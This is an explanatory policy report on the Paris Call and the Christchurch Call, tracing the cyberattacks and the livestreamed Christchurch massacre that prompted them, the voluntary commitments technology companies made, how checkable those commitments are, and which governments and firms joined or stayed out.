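# The Christchurch Call and the Paris Call: what technology companies promised alongside governments, what they did, and what this suggests for frontier AI

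## What are the two Calls, and how did they come about?

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace (November 2018) and the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online (May 2019) are public pledges that both governments and technology companies joined. President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call, which concerns cyberattacks and the security of digital products. He and Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, launched the Christchurch Call, which covers content such as footage that an attacker films and broadcasts. A government, company or organisation becomes a supporter by publicly endorsing one of the Calls. Neither Call is a law, so supporters face no legal penalty if they then do nothing.

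Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have since made their own voluntary safety promises, some at government-hosted summits. The two Calls are older, so there is a longer record of what companies did after making their promises.

### The cyberattacks of 2017 and the road to Paris

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began to spread around the world. It encrypted the files on a computer and displayed a demand for payment. It was also a worm, copying itself from machine to machine through a flaw in the file-sharing component of Microsoft Windows, without anyone opening an attachment. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a tool for exploiting the flaw a month earlier, and Microsoft said the tool came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many owners had not installed it. WannaCry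 reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used, and it then spread through company networks with the same leaked tool and with passwords it collected along the way. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files, even if they paid. Firms far from Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, lost large parts of their computer systems. In February 2018 the American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military, and the White House put the damage in the billions of dollars.

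In both cases, other governments blamed a state, the flaw was in a private company's product, and most of the victims were businesses and civilians. Only an agreement that included both states and companies could have covered the alleged attackers as well as the companies that make and repair the software.

States, meanwhile, were failing to agree among themselves. For years the United Nations had convened Groups of Governmental Experts, small panels of national representatives, to work out cyber norms (shared, usually non-binding expectations about how states or companies behave in cyberspace). The 2013 panel agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and the 2015 panel added a list of voluntary norms. The next panel ended in June 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on how the law applies, and in particular whether to include the right of self-defence, countermeasures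 and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's expert objected that such language would legitimise military action in cyberspace. The panel worked by consensus, so a few objectors could block the report.

In February 2017, three months before WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had proposed something much more ambitious: a "Digital Geneva Convention", modelled on the 1949 convention that protects civilians in war. States would bind themselves by treaty not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence about who was behind them. Smith repeated the call after WannaCry, which closely fitted his argument about stockpiled flaws. Governments did not open negotiations on such a treaty.

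In April 2018, Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and 31 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an agreement without government signatories. They promised to protect their customers everywhere and not to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses.

Macron brought governments back in with the Paris Call, which he launched on 12 November 2018 at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, held that year at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. According to Digital Watch's *Macron launches Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, the declaration echoes the UN experts' earlier finding that international law applies in cyberspace. Its supporters also commit to preventing, among other things, foreign interference in elections and "hacking back", in which a private victim of a cyberattack breaks into the attacker's systems. Hundreds of companies and organisations and about fifty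 governments supported it from the start, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

### The Christchurch attack and its video

The Christchurch Call was a response to a single attack. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, during Friday prayers. He killed 51 people, and another 40 suffered gunshot injuries. The account by the Royal Commission of Inquiry, which New Zealand's government set up afterwards, shows that he had planned the publicity along with the killing. At 1.28 pm he posted a message on 8chan, a discussion board known for attracting people with white supremacist views, and directed its readers to his Facebook page. At 1.33 pm he began to broadcast live on Facebook from a camera on his helmet. He opened fire at the first mosque at 1.40 pm. The broadcast stopped at 1.51 pm, just before he reached the second mosque.

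Facebook published its own figures within days. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), by the company's vice-president for product management, reported that fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast and that the video had about 4,000 views in total before Facebook removed it. In the first 24 hours, the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. An earlier post, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), gave the total as about 1.5 million.

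Nobody outside the company checked these numbers before it released them. The 4,000 views were of the original video only. About one in five copies got past the filters, and Rosen did not say how many people watched those.

Two safeguards had failed during the broadcast. Facebook's automatic detection missed the video because, according to Rosen, such software needs thousands of examples of a given kind of content to learn from, and footage of this kind was rare. He added that a more sensitive system might flag huge numbers of harmless video game streams, making real emergencies harder to find. The second safeguard was user reports, which Facebook reviewed first when they concerned live videos, but no user reported this one while it was live. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, at about 2.02 pm by the Commission's timings, when police were already at the second mosque.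 Facebook did not prioritise that report because its fast track for recently ended broadcasts covered only reports of suicide. The company removed the video after New Zealand Police contacted it. *After Christchurch* (Bromell, 2021), a working paper from Victoria University of Wellington, says the video had by then been online for nearly an hour.

What happened to the copies depended on hashing, in which software computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from an image, video or text. Companies can compare hashes to recognise copies of a file without exchanging the file itself.

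Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had already founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in July 2017 to disrupt terrorist use of their platforms. Its members share hashes of known terrorist material in a common database, so that when one company identifies a file, the others can find it too.

Facebook hashed the original video so that its systems could catch copies that looked much the same, but many copies looked different. Rosen said a core group of people kept re-editing the video to evade detection, while a much larger number evaded it by accident when they filmed a television or recorded their own screens. News outlets and websites also cut the footage into new formats. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions, shared them through GIFCT, and matched the soundtrack where the picture had changed too much.

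The video also spread from Facebook to Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. The Royal Commission heard of people who saw it unintentionally because it played automatically in their feeds. Survivors watched it in their hospital beds. Bromell notes that YouTube at one point reported removing a copy every second. New Zealand's largest telecommunications companies blocked access to sites that hosted it. More than a month later, a researcher found a re-edited version on YouTube with 773,009 views, nearly 200 times Facebook's count for the original.

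### From the attack to the Paris summit

Facebook came under pressure from several sides. The Spinoff's *Facebook's three seismic weeks grappling with Christchurch* (2019) describes an advertisers' campaign in New Zealand and a proposed Australian law that could fine companies 10 per cent of their global turnover and send executives to prison. Ardern told parliament that Facebook was the publisher of the video. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly asked for regulation along lines he set out himself, but said that major changes to live video would "fundamentally break what livestreaming is for".

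Ardern has since described this as a brief opportunity. Journalists kept asking whether Facebook's executives had been in touch, and in *Jacinda Ardern calls for stronger social media accountability in preventing online harm* (McNamara, 2026), she recalls sensing that governments had "maybe just a little bit more power than the companies at that moment". She was speaking seven years later and has a stake in the story, but the events of those weeks support her account reasonably well.

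Ardern used that advantage to build a coalition. France had begun work on the same problem and chaired the G7 group of large economies that year, so she approached Macron. On 24 April the two governments announced a meeting of national leaders and technology executives. Scoop's *NZ and France seek to end use of social media for terrorism* (2019) reproduces their statement, which said the aim was to end the use of social media to organise and promote terrorism. In an interview for *'We all need to act'* (2019), by New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, Ardern described a narrower target, saying the Call was "very specifically focussed" on the kind of livestreamed murder that had just taken place.

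Ardern and Macron chaired the summit in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after the attack. RNZ's *Tech companies and 17 govts sign up to Christchurch Call* (2019) reported that 17 countries, the European Commission and the major technology companies joined. Governments and companies each took on a separate list of commitments, and a third list applied to both.

### Why a voluntary commitment?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal duty or penalty. The Christchurch Call sets out "collective, voluntary commitments from Governments and online service providers". Online service providers are the companies that host or carry users' content.

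States conclude a treaty under international law, usually have to ratify it at home, and are obliged to one another to carry it out once it is in force. Technology companies cannot be parties to such a treaty. It affects them indirectly, through the laws each state passes to implement it. An industry code applies to companies directly, but companies typically write it themselves, sometimes with a regulator observing, and governments promise nothing in it. The Tech Accord is one such code. The two Calls have the diplomatic setting of a treaty and the voluntary character of a code, and in each Call governments and companies make promises in the same document.

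The case for giving the Paris Call this form rested on who owns the internet. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world*, published on the day of the launch, argued that states cannot secure the internet alone because data centres, undersea cables and devices, unlike land, sea and air, are mostly in private hands. In his launch speech, Macron argued more broadly for a course between an internet that companies run for themselves, which he called Californian, and one under tight state control, which he called Chinese. Microsoft's argument is a sound reason to include companies, but it doesn't explain why the result should not bind anyone. The history suggests that the Call was non-binding because a binding agreement was not achievable. Microsoft had asked for a treaty and not got one, and the UN's experts had failed to agree even on a report.

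Ardern's reasons were similar. In her 2019 *New York Times* article, *How To Stop The Next Christchurch Massacre*, she called the Call "a voluntary framework" and wrote that New Zealand could change its own gun laws but could not stop the spread of violent content by itself. Later, in *There's a model for governing AI. Here it is*, she added that her government had to move quickly and that existing institutions "weren't equipped to deal with this problem". Speed probably mattered most. Governments do not negotiate and ratify treaties in two months, and the opening Ardern had sensed might not have lasted through a longer process.

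Bill Bennett, a technology correspondent, told RNZ in April 2019 that only a voluntary approach would get American technology companies to sign, since they did not regard themselves as responsible for what users published. This was his interpretation, not the conveners' stated reason. Paul Ash, the New Zealand official who coordinated the Call, said something close to this in 2023. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Special Envoy Jacinda Ardern Assembles Stanford Scholars for Discussion on Technology Governance* records him describing a new form of diplomacy in which the participants meet "somewhere in the Venn diagram where our interests overlap". A pledge made on those terms will tend to contain only what every party can accept.

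Critics saw this limit from the start. Simon Bridges, then leader of New Zealand's opposition, doubted that a global conversation would lead to anything meaningful. Peter Thompson, a media scholar at Victoria University of Wellington, accepted that international rules are hard to negotiate and thought the Call was an important first step. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Beyond the Christchurch Call* (2019) summarises his argument that strong domestic regulation was also needed to hold the companies to account. Bromell objected to the goal itself. He argued that governments could not "eliminate" such content without censorship severe enough to destroy the free and open internet that the Call promises to protect.

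### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Microsoft proposes a Digital Geneva Convention |
| May and June 2017 | WannaCry and NotPetya spread; the UN expert group ends without a report |
| July 2017 | Four technology companies found GIFCT |
| April 2018 | 34 companies sign the Cybersecurity Tech Accord |
| 12 November 2018 | Macron launches the Paris Call |
| 15 March 2019 | A gunman kills 51 people in Christchurch and broadcasts the attack on Facebook |
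| 24 April 2019 | New Zealand and France announce the Paris summit |
| 15 May 2019 | Governments and companies adopt the Christchurch Call |
| September 2019 | GIFCT's members agree to turn it into an independent organisation |
| May 2021 | The United States joins the Christchurch Call |
| November 2021 | The United States joins the Paris Call |
| May 2024 | New Zealand and France announce a charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, to coordinate the Christchurch Call |

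## What exactly did the companies promise?

Neither Call carries a penalty, so anyone who wants to hold a company to its promise has only the wording to go by. The Christchurch Call is more detailed. It lists five commitments for governments, seven for online service providers, and thirteen that the two groups make together. The Paris Call lists nine principles for all its supporters, and companies have to work out for themselves which ones require anything of them.

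### The seven company commitments in the Christchurch Call

In the Christchurch Call's broadest commitment, companies promise measures "seeking to prevent the upload" of terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) and its spread on social media and similar services. These measures include its "immediate and permanent removal". In practice, preventing upload means software checks each file before anyone else can see it, as Facebook's did with most copies of the Christchurch video.

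Upload filters of this kind drew some of the strongest objections. Dozens of people from civil society, universities and the technical community contributed to *Civil Society Positions on Christchurch Call Pledge* (2019), a document for a meeting with Ardern the day before the summit. They wanted the Call to exclude such filters, partly because companies could later use them against other kinds of speech. They also feared that evidence would be lost, since the International Criminal Court and European prosecutors have used extremist footage to bring charges. The final text kept the promise to prevent uploads, but added that removal is "without prejudice to law enforcement and user appeals requirements", which allows a company to keep a copy for investigators.

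Two commitments deal with the companies' own rules. Companies promise to publish the consequences of sharing terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) and to describe how they detect and remove it. They also promise to enforce the rules in line with human rights, give TVEC priority in moderation, close accounts "where appropriate" and run an efficient appeals process. Users can appeal blocked uploads as well as removed posts, which matters because only the user and the company know about a blocked upload. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, criticised much of the Call but welcomed these promises as consistent with the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for fair content moderation.

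Companies promised "immediate, effective measures" against the specific risk of people livestreaming terrorist and violent extremist content, including identifying content for review in real time. This promise responds to the Christchurch attack, where Facebook did not notice the broadcast until it was over. Companies did not promise to delay or suspend live video. In *Gordon Campbell on the Christchurch Call, and Lizzo*, the New Zealand journalist Gordon Campbell considered it a crucial omission that the Call did not demand an end to Facebook's livestreaming service.

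Companies also promise to publish regular reports on how much terrorist and violent extremist content they detect and remove, and what kind of content it is. The reporting has to be "measurable" and follow a "clear methodology".

The longest commitment covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which content a user sees next. Companies promise to review algorithms and other processes that may drive users towards TVEC or amplify it, and to "implement changes where this occurs". Finally, they promise to coordinate across the industry, for instance by investing in and expanding GIFCT.

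### What companies promised jointly with governments

In the most practical of the thirteen joint commitments, governments and companies promise to develop processes for responding "rapidly, effectively and in a coordinated manner" to the spread of TVEC in the hours after an attack. The text says this "may require" a shared crisis protocol, which sets out in advance who alerts whom and what information they exchange.

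Companies and governments also jointly committed to help smaller platforms remove TVEC, including by sharing hashes, and to cooperate with police investigations. They agreed to speed up research on detection and share the results "through open channels". They also agreed to develop ways of steering users away from TVEC, "based on trusted information sharing" about what algorithms do, which implies that companies will tell governments something about their systems. As in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, governments are to protect human rights and companies are to respect them.

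Joint promises make it easier to shift blame. If the governments and companies had failed to produce a crisis protocol, each government could have blamed the companies, and each company could have blamed the others.

### The companies' own nine steps

On the day of the summit, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter also published a list of nine steps, five for each company to take individually and four for them to take together. Wright (2019), a technology journalist, noted that the steps were non-binding too, and that only Microsoft seemed to have posted the full text.

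According to Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content*, each company would:

1. update its terms of use to "expressly prohibit" the distribution of TVEC;
2. give users a clear and easy way to report it;
3. keep investing in detection technology;
4. identify appropriate checks on livestreaming;
5. publish regular transparency reports.

Together they would:

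6. develop shared data sets and detection tools;
7. create a crisis protocol;
8. educate the public about TVEC;
9. support research and organisations that work against hate.

In places the nine steps are firmer than the Call. The companies would "create a protocol" and set up incident management teams, whereas the Call says only that a protocol "may" be required. Their reporting systems would have enough categories for them to act quickly on reports of terrorist content. That addresses Facebook's failure in March to prioritise the first report of the Christchurch video.

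In other places the companies' own commitments are weaker than the Call. For livestreaming, "immediate, effective measures" became "appropriate checks", which would depend on the service and might include rating or vetting streamers. "Measurable" reporting became reporting with a "reasonable and explainable methodology". The commitments do not mention user appeals, the review of recommendation algorithms, or human rights. *The Christchurch Call* (2019), by Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights online, called the omission of human rights "worrisome". It pointed out that three of the five companies belonged to the Global Network Initiative, whose members pledge to respect free expression and privacy.

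All five companies had also joined the Call, so they were still committed to the promises that the nine steps left out. But the nine steps were the actions they announced in their own names, so it is significant that the promise closest to their core business is missing.

### What the qualifiers do

The phrase "may include" appears three times in the Christchurch Call's company commitments, each time before examples. Shared hash databases are one of these examples, so a company that shared no hashes would not have broken its promise as long as it took some other specific measure against uploads.

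Campbell mocked this wording, especially the commitment on algorithms, which he read as promising little more than a review. He is right that the examples are optional. Companies don't have to redirect users to other material or build ways of reporting on their algorithms. But he underrates the main clause, in which companies commit to make changes where their algorithms lead users to TVEC. That commitment is not optional, but it is weak because the company running the algorithm also decides whether it leads users there.

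The clause about trade secrets is part of the same commitment. Any reporting mechanism is to be developed with several kinds of stakeholder, "without compromising trade secrets" or making company practices less effective "through unnecessary disclosure". The concern about effectiveness is sensible, because people could use an exact explanation of how a filter recognises a video to evade it. The trade secrets clause protects companies from competitors. Almost every detail of a recommendation algorithm is commercially valuable, so a company could refuse nearly any request on this ground, and the Call gives nobody else the power to decide which disclosures are unnecessary.

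Other qualifiers guard against removing too much. A company that deleted all footage of violence, including news reports and evidence of war crimes, would come closer to "eliminating" TVEC but would break its promises on human rights.

The Call leaves out some subjects altogether. Campbell noted that it does not mention encryption, although people had shared the Christchurch video on WhatsApp, Facebook's encrypted messaging service. *Christchurch call* (2019), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argued that the conveners had avoided criticising the companies' advertising business in order to get them to sign.

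### The Paris Call's nine principles

The supporters of the Paris Call promised less than a list of nine principles might suggest. In the text that the French Foreign Ministry published, they "affirm our willingness to work together" and to carry out cooperative measures, "notably in order to":

1. prevent, and recover from, cyberattacks that seriously harm people and critical infrastructure;
2. protect the "public core" of the internet, such as the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones;
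3. strengthen their capacity to prevent foreign interference in elections;
4. prevent the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for competitive advantage;
5. stop the spread of malicious software and techniques;
6. strengthen the security of digital products and services "throughout their lifecycle and supply chain";
7. support better cyber hygiene, meaning routine precautions such as secure logins;
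8. take steps to prevent private actors from hacking back;
9. promote international norms of responsible behaviour.

Six of the nine principles mainly concern the conduct of states, though the line between these and the other three isn't sharp. The wording on intellectual property, for example, comes from a 2015 statement by the G20, a group of large economies, about what states should do, but the Paris version is not limited to states. The Paris Peace Forum (2023) cited the principles on infrastructure and malicious software, as well as the one on hacking back, when it addressed cyber mercenaries.

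The principles on product security, cyber hygiene and hacking back require something substantive of companies. On product security, *The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018), a set of questions and answers that the French Foreign Ministry issued with the Call, stated that companies "must commit" to keeping products secure for "a sufficient duration", and that security by default must become the norm for all digital products. Neither point is in the declaration that companies endorsed.

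The meaning of "cyber hygiene" was still vague three years later. Paris Call's *Advancing International Cyber Norms* (2021) collects the recommendations of a working group chaired by Microsoft, the Finnish security company F-Secure and the University of Florence. Participants wanted agreement on what cyber hygiene includes and who should do what, and they questioned whether a voluntary approach was enough. They also warned against making individual users responsible for cyber hygiene, which would relieve the makers of insecure products of too much responsibility.

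The principle on hacking back is the closest the Paris Call comes to a prohibition for companies, but it has two gaps. Its literal wording commits supporters to preventing others from hacking back and only implies that a company must refrain from doing so itself. It also covers only hacking that private actors do for themselves or for other private actors, so a company that hacks back on behalf of a government falls outside it. The official questions and answers were again stronger, stating that offensive activity by private actors "must be prohibited", and a summary that ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, reproduced with the text says supporters promise to "clamp down on" it. The 2021 working group tried to close the second gap by recommending that states not use companies for hacking back.

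Hacking back is also hard to define. *Cyberspace trust and security* (2018), by France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, already noted the number of overlapping terms, including "active cyber defense" and "gray zone". The working group favoured the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's definition: unauthorised access to a computer or network, after an attack, in order to steal data or otherwise harm the attacker. This leaves companies free to fight off an ongoing attack inside their own networks or, with consent, their customers' networks. Microsoft belongs to the Tech Accord and helped lead the working group, and technology companies have an obvious interest in a narrow definition. Still, their argument that a broad ban could catch ordinary security work is fair.

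The only promise in the Paris Call that came with a date was to meet again at two conferences in 2019. France did not want "a complex system or bureaucracy" to monitor the results, and planned only an initial assessment after a year.

### Could an outsider check the promises?

A promise is easy to check when it is clear who will do what, how much of it, and by when. The table rates the wording of twenty of the companies' promises on these points: their seven commitments in the Christchurch Call, the joint commitment on crises, the nine steps, and the three Paris principles that require something of companies. The ratings don't cover what companies later did.

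| Promise | Actor | Action | Measure | Deadline | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Christchurch Call* | | | | | |
| Prevent upload and spread | Each company | Specific measures, removal | None | "Immediate" | Partly, by searching for known videos |
| Publish rules on TVEC | Each company | Publish consequences and procedures | The published rules | None | Yes |
| Enforce rules, with appeals | Each company | Prioritise TVEC, hear appeals | "Efficient" | None | Partly; the process is visible, most decisions are not |
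| Reduce livestreaming risk | Each company | Real-time review, among others | "Effective" | "Immediate" | Hardly |
| Report publicly | Each company | Publish quantity and nature of TVEC | "Measurable", no common unit | "Regular" | Partly |
| Review algorithms | Each company | Review, and change where needed | None | None | No |
| Work together | Companies jointly | Coordinate, for instance through GIFCT | None | None | Partly |
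| Respond to crises | Companies and governments | Develop processes | "Rapidly, effectively" | None | Partly |
| *Nine steps* | | | | | |
| Terms of use | Each company | Expressly prohibit TVEC | The published terms | None | Yes |
| User reporting | Each company | Offer at least one method | "Clear, conspicuous, and easy to use" | None | Yes, by trying it |
| Detection technology | Each company | Keep investing | No amount | None | No |
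| Livestreaming | Each company | Identify appropriate checks | None | None | Hardly |
| Transparency reports | Each company | Publish reports | "Explainable methodology" | "Regular" | Partly |
| Shared technology | Companies with others | Build data sets and tools | None | None | Partly |
| Crisis protocol | Companies with others | Create a protocol | "Minimal delay" | None | Partly |
| Education | Companies with others | Educate the public | None | None | Hardly |
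| Hate and bigotry | Companies jointly | Support research and NGOs | No amount | None | Hardly |
| *Paris Call* | | | | | |
| Product security | All supporters | "Strengthen" | None | None | No |
| Cyber hygiene | All supporters | "Support efforts" | None | None | No |
| Hacking back | All supporters | "Take steps to prevent" | None | None | Only if a case comes to light |

None of the twenty commitments has a date. The Call uses the word "immediate" but does not say when the time starts. Describing the same removal of the Christchurch broadcast, Global Partners Digital credits Facebook with taking it down within minutes of learning about it, while Bromell counts nearly an hour online.

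Outsiders can fully check only three of the promises in the table, all of which concern things that companies show to the public: their published rules, terms of use and reporting buttons. Outsiders learn about algorithms, livestreaming checks and spending on detection mostly when a company chooses to tell them.

#### "Measurable" reporting

On paper, the promise of public reporting is one of the best in the Christchurch Call. Each company is to publish reports on a clearly defined subject, and outsiders can at least check whether a report exists.

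The Call requires figures only for content "being detected and removed", so a company can keep its promise without reporting what it missed. Suppose that users post 1,000 terrorist videos on a platform in one year and the company removes 800. The next year users post 10,000 and it removes 5,000. Its report will show removals rising more than sixfold, although the share it removed fell from 80 to 50 per cent and the number it missed rose from 200 to 5,000. To tell whether the platform had become safer, readers would need an independent estimate of how much TVEC remained online or how many people saw it.

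Comparing companies is harder still, because each may count different things. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was still working to standardise how platforms report on terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC). To be checkable, the promise would have needed to require reports at fixed intervals, in a common unit and with an outside audit.

#### Security "throughout their lifecycle"

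Suppose a company endorses the Paris Call, sells a home router and stops issuing security updates for it after three years, while many customers still use it. Has the company broken its promise under the Call's principle on product security?

It's impossible to say. The principle applies to all supporters, so it gives the manufacturer no duty distinct from that of the shop, the customer or the government. The action is to "strengthen" security, with no minimum, so the company could point to any improvement over its previous router. A lifecycle might end when the company stops selling the router, when it stops supporting it or when the last customer throws it away. The French government's "sufficient duration" leaves open how long is sufficient.

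The 2021 working group saw much the same problem. It described products as particularly vulnerable at the end of their life, because flaws discovered then may go unrepaired, and it wanted responsibility to be allocated more clearly. One workable promise would be for each manufacturer to state publicly, at the time of sale, until what date it will supply security updates. Any customer could then check whether it did. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* similarly recommended that each of the Call's working groups have concrete goals.

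### The missing definition

The Christchurch Call does not define the content it is meant to eliminate. *Civil Society Positions on Christchurch Call Pledge* treats this as a central concern. The meaning of "terrorism" varies between countries and even between translations, and the paper warns that governments could interpret it to suit themselves and use the Call against political critics, journalists, minorities and refugees. EFF accused two of the Call's signatories, Jordan and Spain, of using anti-terror measures to silence speech. EDRi feared that police and companies would decide for themselves which content counted.

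Lisa Schirch (2019), writing in The Hill in *Response to ‘Christchurch Call’ must define violent extremism, include civil society*, shared the worry about censorship. She added that companies also need a definition of violent extremism, because it would give them red lines to act on. On this view, the lack of a definition could lead companies to remove too little content as well as too much.

The Christchurch Call does not define "online service providers" either. Civil society groups wanted the term to cover only platforms that carry users' posts, not internet access providers or other infrastructure. New Zealand's government told them it was aiming at social media, but EFF regretted that the text did not make this distinction. The concern was practical because New Zealand's internet providers had already blocked whole sites after the attack without a legal order. The commitment on uploads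 does refer to "social media and similar content-sharing services", which partly addresses the concern.

One reply is that the supporters could not have agreed on a definition of TVEC. Global Partners Digital listed the lack of a definition as its first complaint, but accepted that no universally agreed definition exists and that the Call was not the place to write one. A 2022 study for GIFCT by Katy Vaughan of Swansea University supports this reply. It compared definitions from international bodies, four countries and GIFCT's four founding companies. Of the four companies, only Meta, Facebook's parent company, had a definition of terrorism. The others relied on official lists of terrorist groups and on definitions of violent extremism, a term she found had no legal definition. The idea that GIFCT should write a shared definition met with scepticism because this was seen as a job for governments.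 The four companies had not agreed on a definition after five years of working together, so 17 governments were unlikely to agree on one in two months.

The drafters of the Christchurch Call seem to have kept to common ground. One of the chairs of the Call's civil society advisory network, writing in The Spinoff's *The Christchurch Call must go beyond ‘don’t livestream mass murder’*, observed that the wording concentrated on areas "less likely to be disputed". According to Bromell, GIFCT similarly limited its hash database to content linked to organisations on a UN sanctions list and to particular attacks, because its members' definitions differed. The database had a separate category for the Christchurch footage.

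Another, weaker reply is that the Call requires respect for human rights. MFAT's *Christchurch Call*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry, confirms that supporters must uphold freedom of expression when they carry out their commitments, and EDRi acknowledged that the text contains such safeguards. Under human rights law, a restriction on speech has to be prescribed by law, necessary and proportionate. A court can apply that test to a statute, but the test is much less help to a moderator deciding whether a video counts as TVEC under a company's own rules. The Call also created no body to tell a government or company that it had gone too far.

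Global Partners Digital also made a smaller request, for a sentence stating that nobody should misuse the terms to restrict legitimate speech. Neither reply addresses it. Supporters could have accepted that sentence without agreeing on a definition, and it is hard to see how any of them could have objected in public.

The gap matters little for footage like the Christchurch video, which would be TVEC under almost any definition, but it matters more for material that only some countries would class as terrorist. In July 2020, 72 per cent of the hashes in GIFCT's database were in the category "glorification of terrorist acts", where a moderator has to judge whether a video praises an attack or reports it.

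## Who joined, who stayed out, and who shaped the texts?

Most supporters of the Christchurch Call did not help write it. New Zealand and France worked out the text with the big platforms in about six weeks, and more than two thirds of the countries that support it today joined after the launch. Most supporters of the Paris Call also endorsed a text that was already public.

### How many supporters?

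On 15 May 2019, 17 countries and the European Commission adopted the Christchurch Call. The New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations* lists nine countries that adopted it at the Paris meeting: France, New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia, Ireland, Jordan, Norway, Senegal and the United Kingdom. Australia, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden joined without attending. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019) counts 18 governments, presumably because it includes the Commission.

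The eight companies were Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube. Google owns YouTube, so there were really seven. Dailymotion and Qwant are French and far smaller than the others.

In September 2019, 31 more countries and two international organisations joined the Christchurch Call. This brought the total to 48 countries and three organisations, according to a statement on Scoop by InternetNZ, the non-profit that manages New Zealand's web addresses. Few states have joined since, but the number of companies has more than doubled. Zoom and Roblox brought the company count to twelve, according to *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Discord, Vimeo and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic followed in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against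 extremist content* (2023).

Paul Ash, by then chief executive of the foundation that coordinates the Call, told The Spinoff in January 2025 that the Call had 56 countries, 19 technology firms and more than 50 civil society organisations as members (*What does Mark Zuckerberg's big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?*, 2025). Badiei had quoted the same figures six months earlier, along with 12 "partner organizations", in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community* (2024). Only the governments and companies have taken on the Call's commitments. The civil society organisations advise them, so counting the whole "community" would overstate how many members have promised anything.

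Launch figures for the Paris Call differ, probably mostly because supporters were still signing up at the time. Microsoft counted 370 signatories, including 51 governments. The World Economic Forum (2018), which joined on the same day, counted only 150 companies and 60 civil society organisations, and the figures in the Council of Europe's *Paris Call on Cyberspace* add up to about 270. By 3 December the total had passed 450, according to CircleID's *Paris Cyber Agreement Has Grown to More Than 450 Signatories* (2018).

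The first governments to join the Paris Call were mostly European. Technology Record's *The Record supports The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* notes that they included all 28 countries then in the European Union and 27 of NATO's 29 members. In April 2025, the four categories of supporters listed on the official website, Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace*, added up to 1,213. The Paris Peace Forum, the annual conference linked to the launch, had already reported 1,200 after the United States and the EU joined in late 2021, so recruitment seems to have almost stopped.

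| Paris Call count | States | Companies | Civil society and others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2018 | More than 50 | 130 | 90 | Council of Europe |
| Soon after the launch | 51 | 328 | 129 | Technology Record |
| After November 2021 | 80 | More than 700 | 350 | Paris Peace Forum |
| April 2025 | 81 | 706 | 390, plus 36 public authorities and local governments | Paris Call |

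Companies are the majority in the latest count, but some are owned by others. PortSwigger's *Dozens of nations and hundreds of organizations have pledged their support* names Microsoft, LinkedIn and GitHub among the early supporters, and Microsoft owns the other two.

### Absent states and platforms

PortSwigger also lists the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran as notable absentees at the Paris Call's launch. Russia's absence matters most for the Call's original purpose, because the principle against attacks on critical infrastructure lacked the support of the government that the United States and Britain had blamed for NotPetya. There is no sign that Russia or China has joined since, and neither supports the Christchurch Call.

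Chinese and Russian companies did join the Paris Call, though their support does not commit their governments to anything. EU Reporter's *#Huawei joins #ParisCall for trust and security in #Cyberspace* covers the Chinese equipment maker's endorsement. The Russian security company Kaspersky went further and co-chaired a working group in 2021 with Cigref, a French association of large technology users, according to Global Security Mag's *Kaspersky unites with Cigref to co-chair Paris Call working group*. Both companies faced American restrictions over security fears, which gave them an obvious reason to want to be listed as supporters.

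8chan, where the gunman announced his attack, and Reddit, where the video spread, were not on the Christchurch Call's launch list. Neither were Telegram and TikTok. Such gaps are a weakness of any voluntary pledge. A promise from 8chan would have changed more than one from Facebook or YouTube, which already had rules against terrorist content and staff to enforce them. But 8chan attracted users by tolerating extremism, so it had little reason to make one.

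### The United States

The Trump administration stayed out of the Paris Call in November 2018 and declined to join the Christchurch Call six months later. It endorsed the Christchurch Call's overall goals but cited free speech concerns, which DFRLab called "unspecified". The concern had some substance, because the First Amendment protects much extremist speech from the American government, though not from companies' own rules. If the government promised to help remove such speech, critics could accuse it of censorship through the companies. Just Security's *Christchurch Calls and Washington Isn't Answering* questioned whether free speech was the full explanation, since Trump himself had called for shutting down parts of the internet that terrorists used for recruitment.

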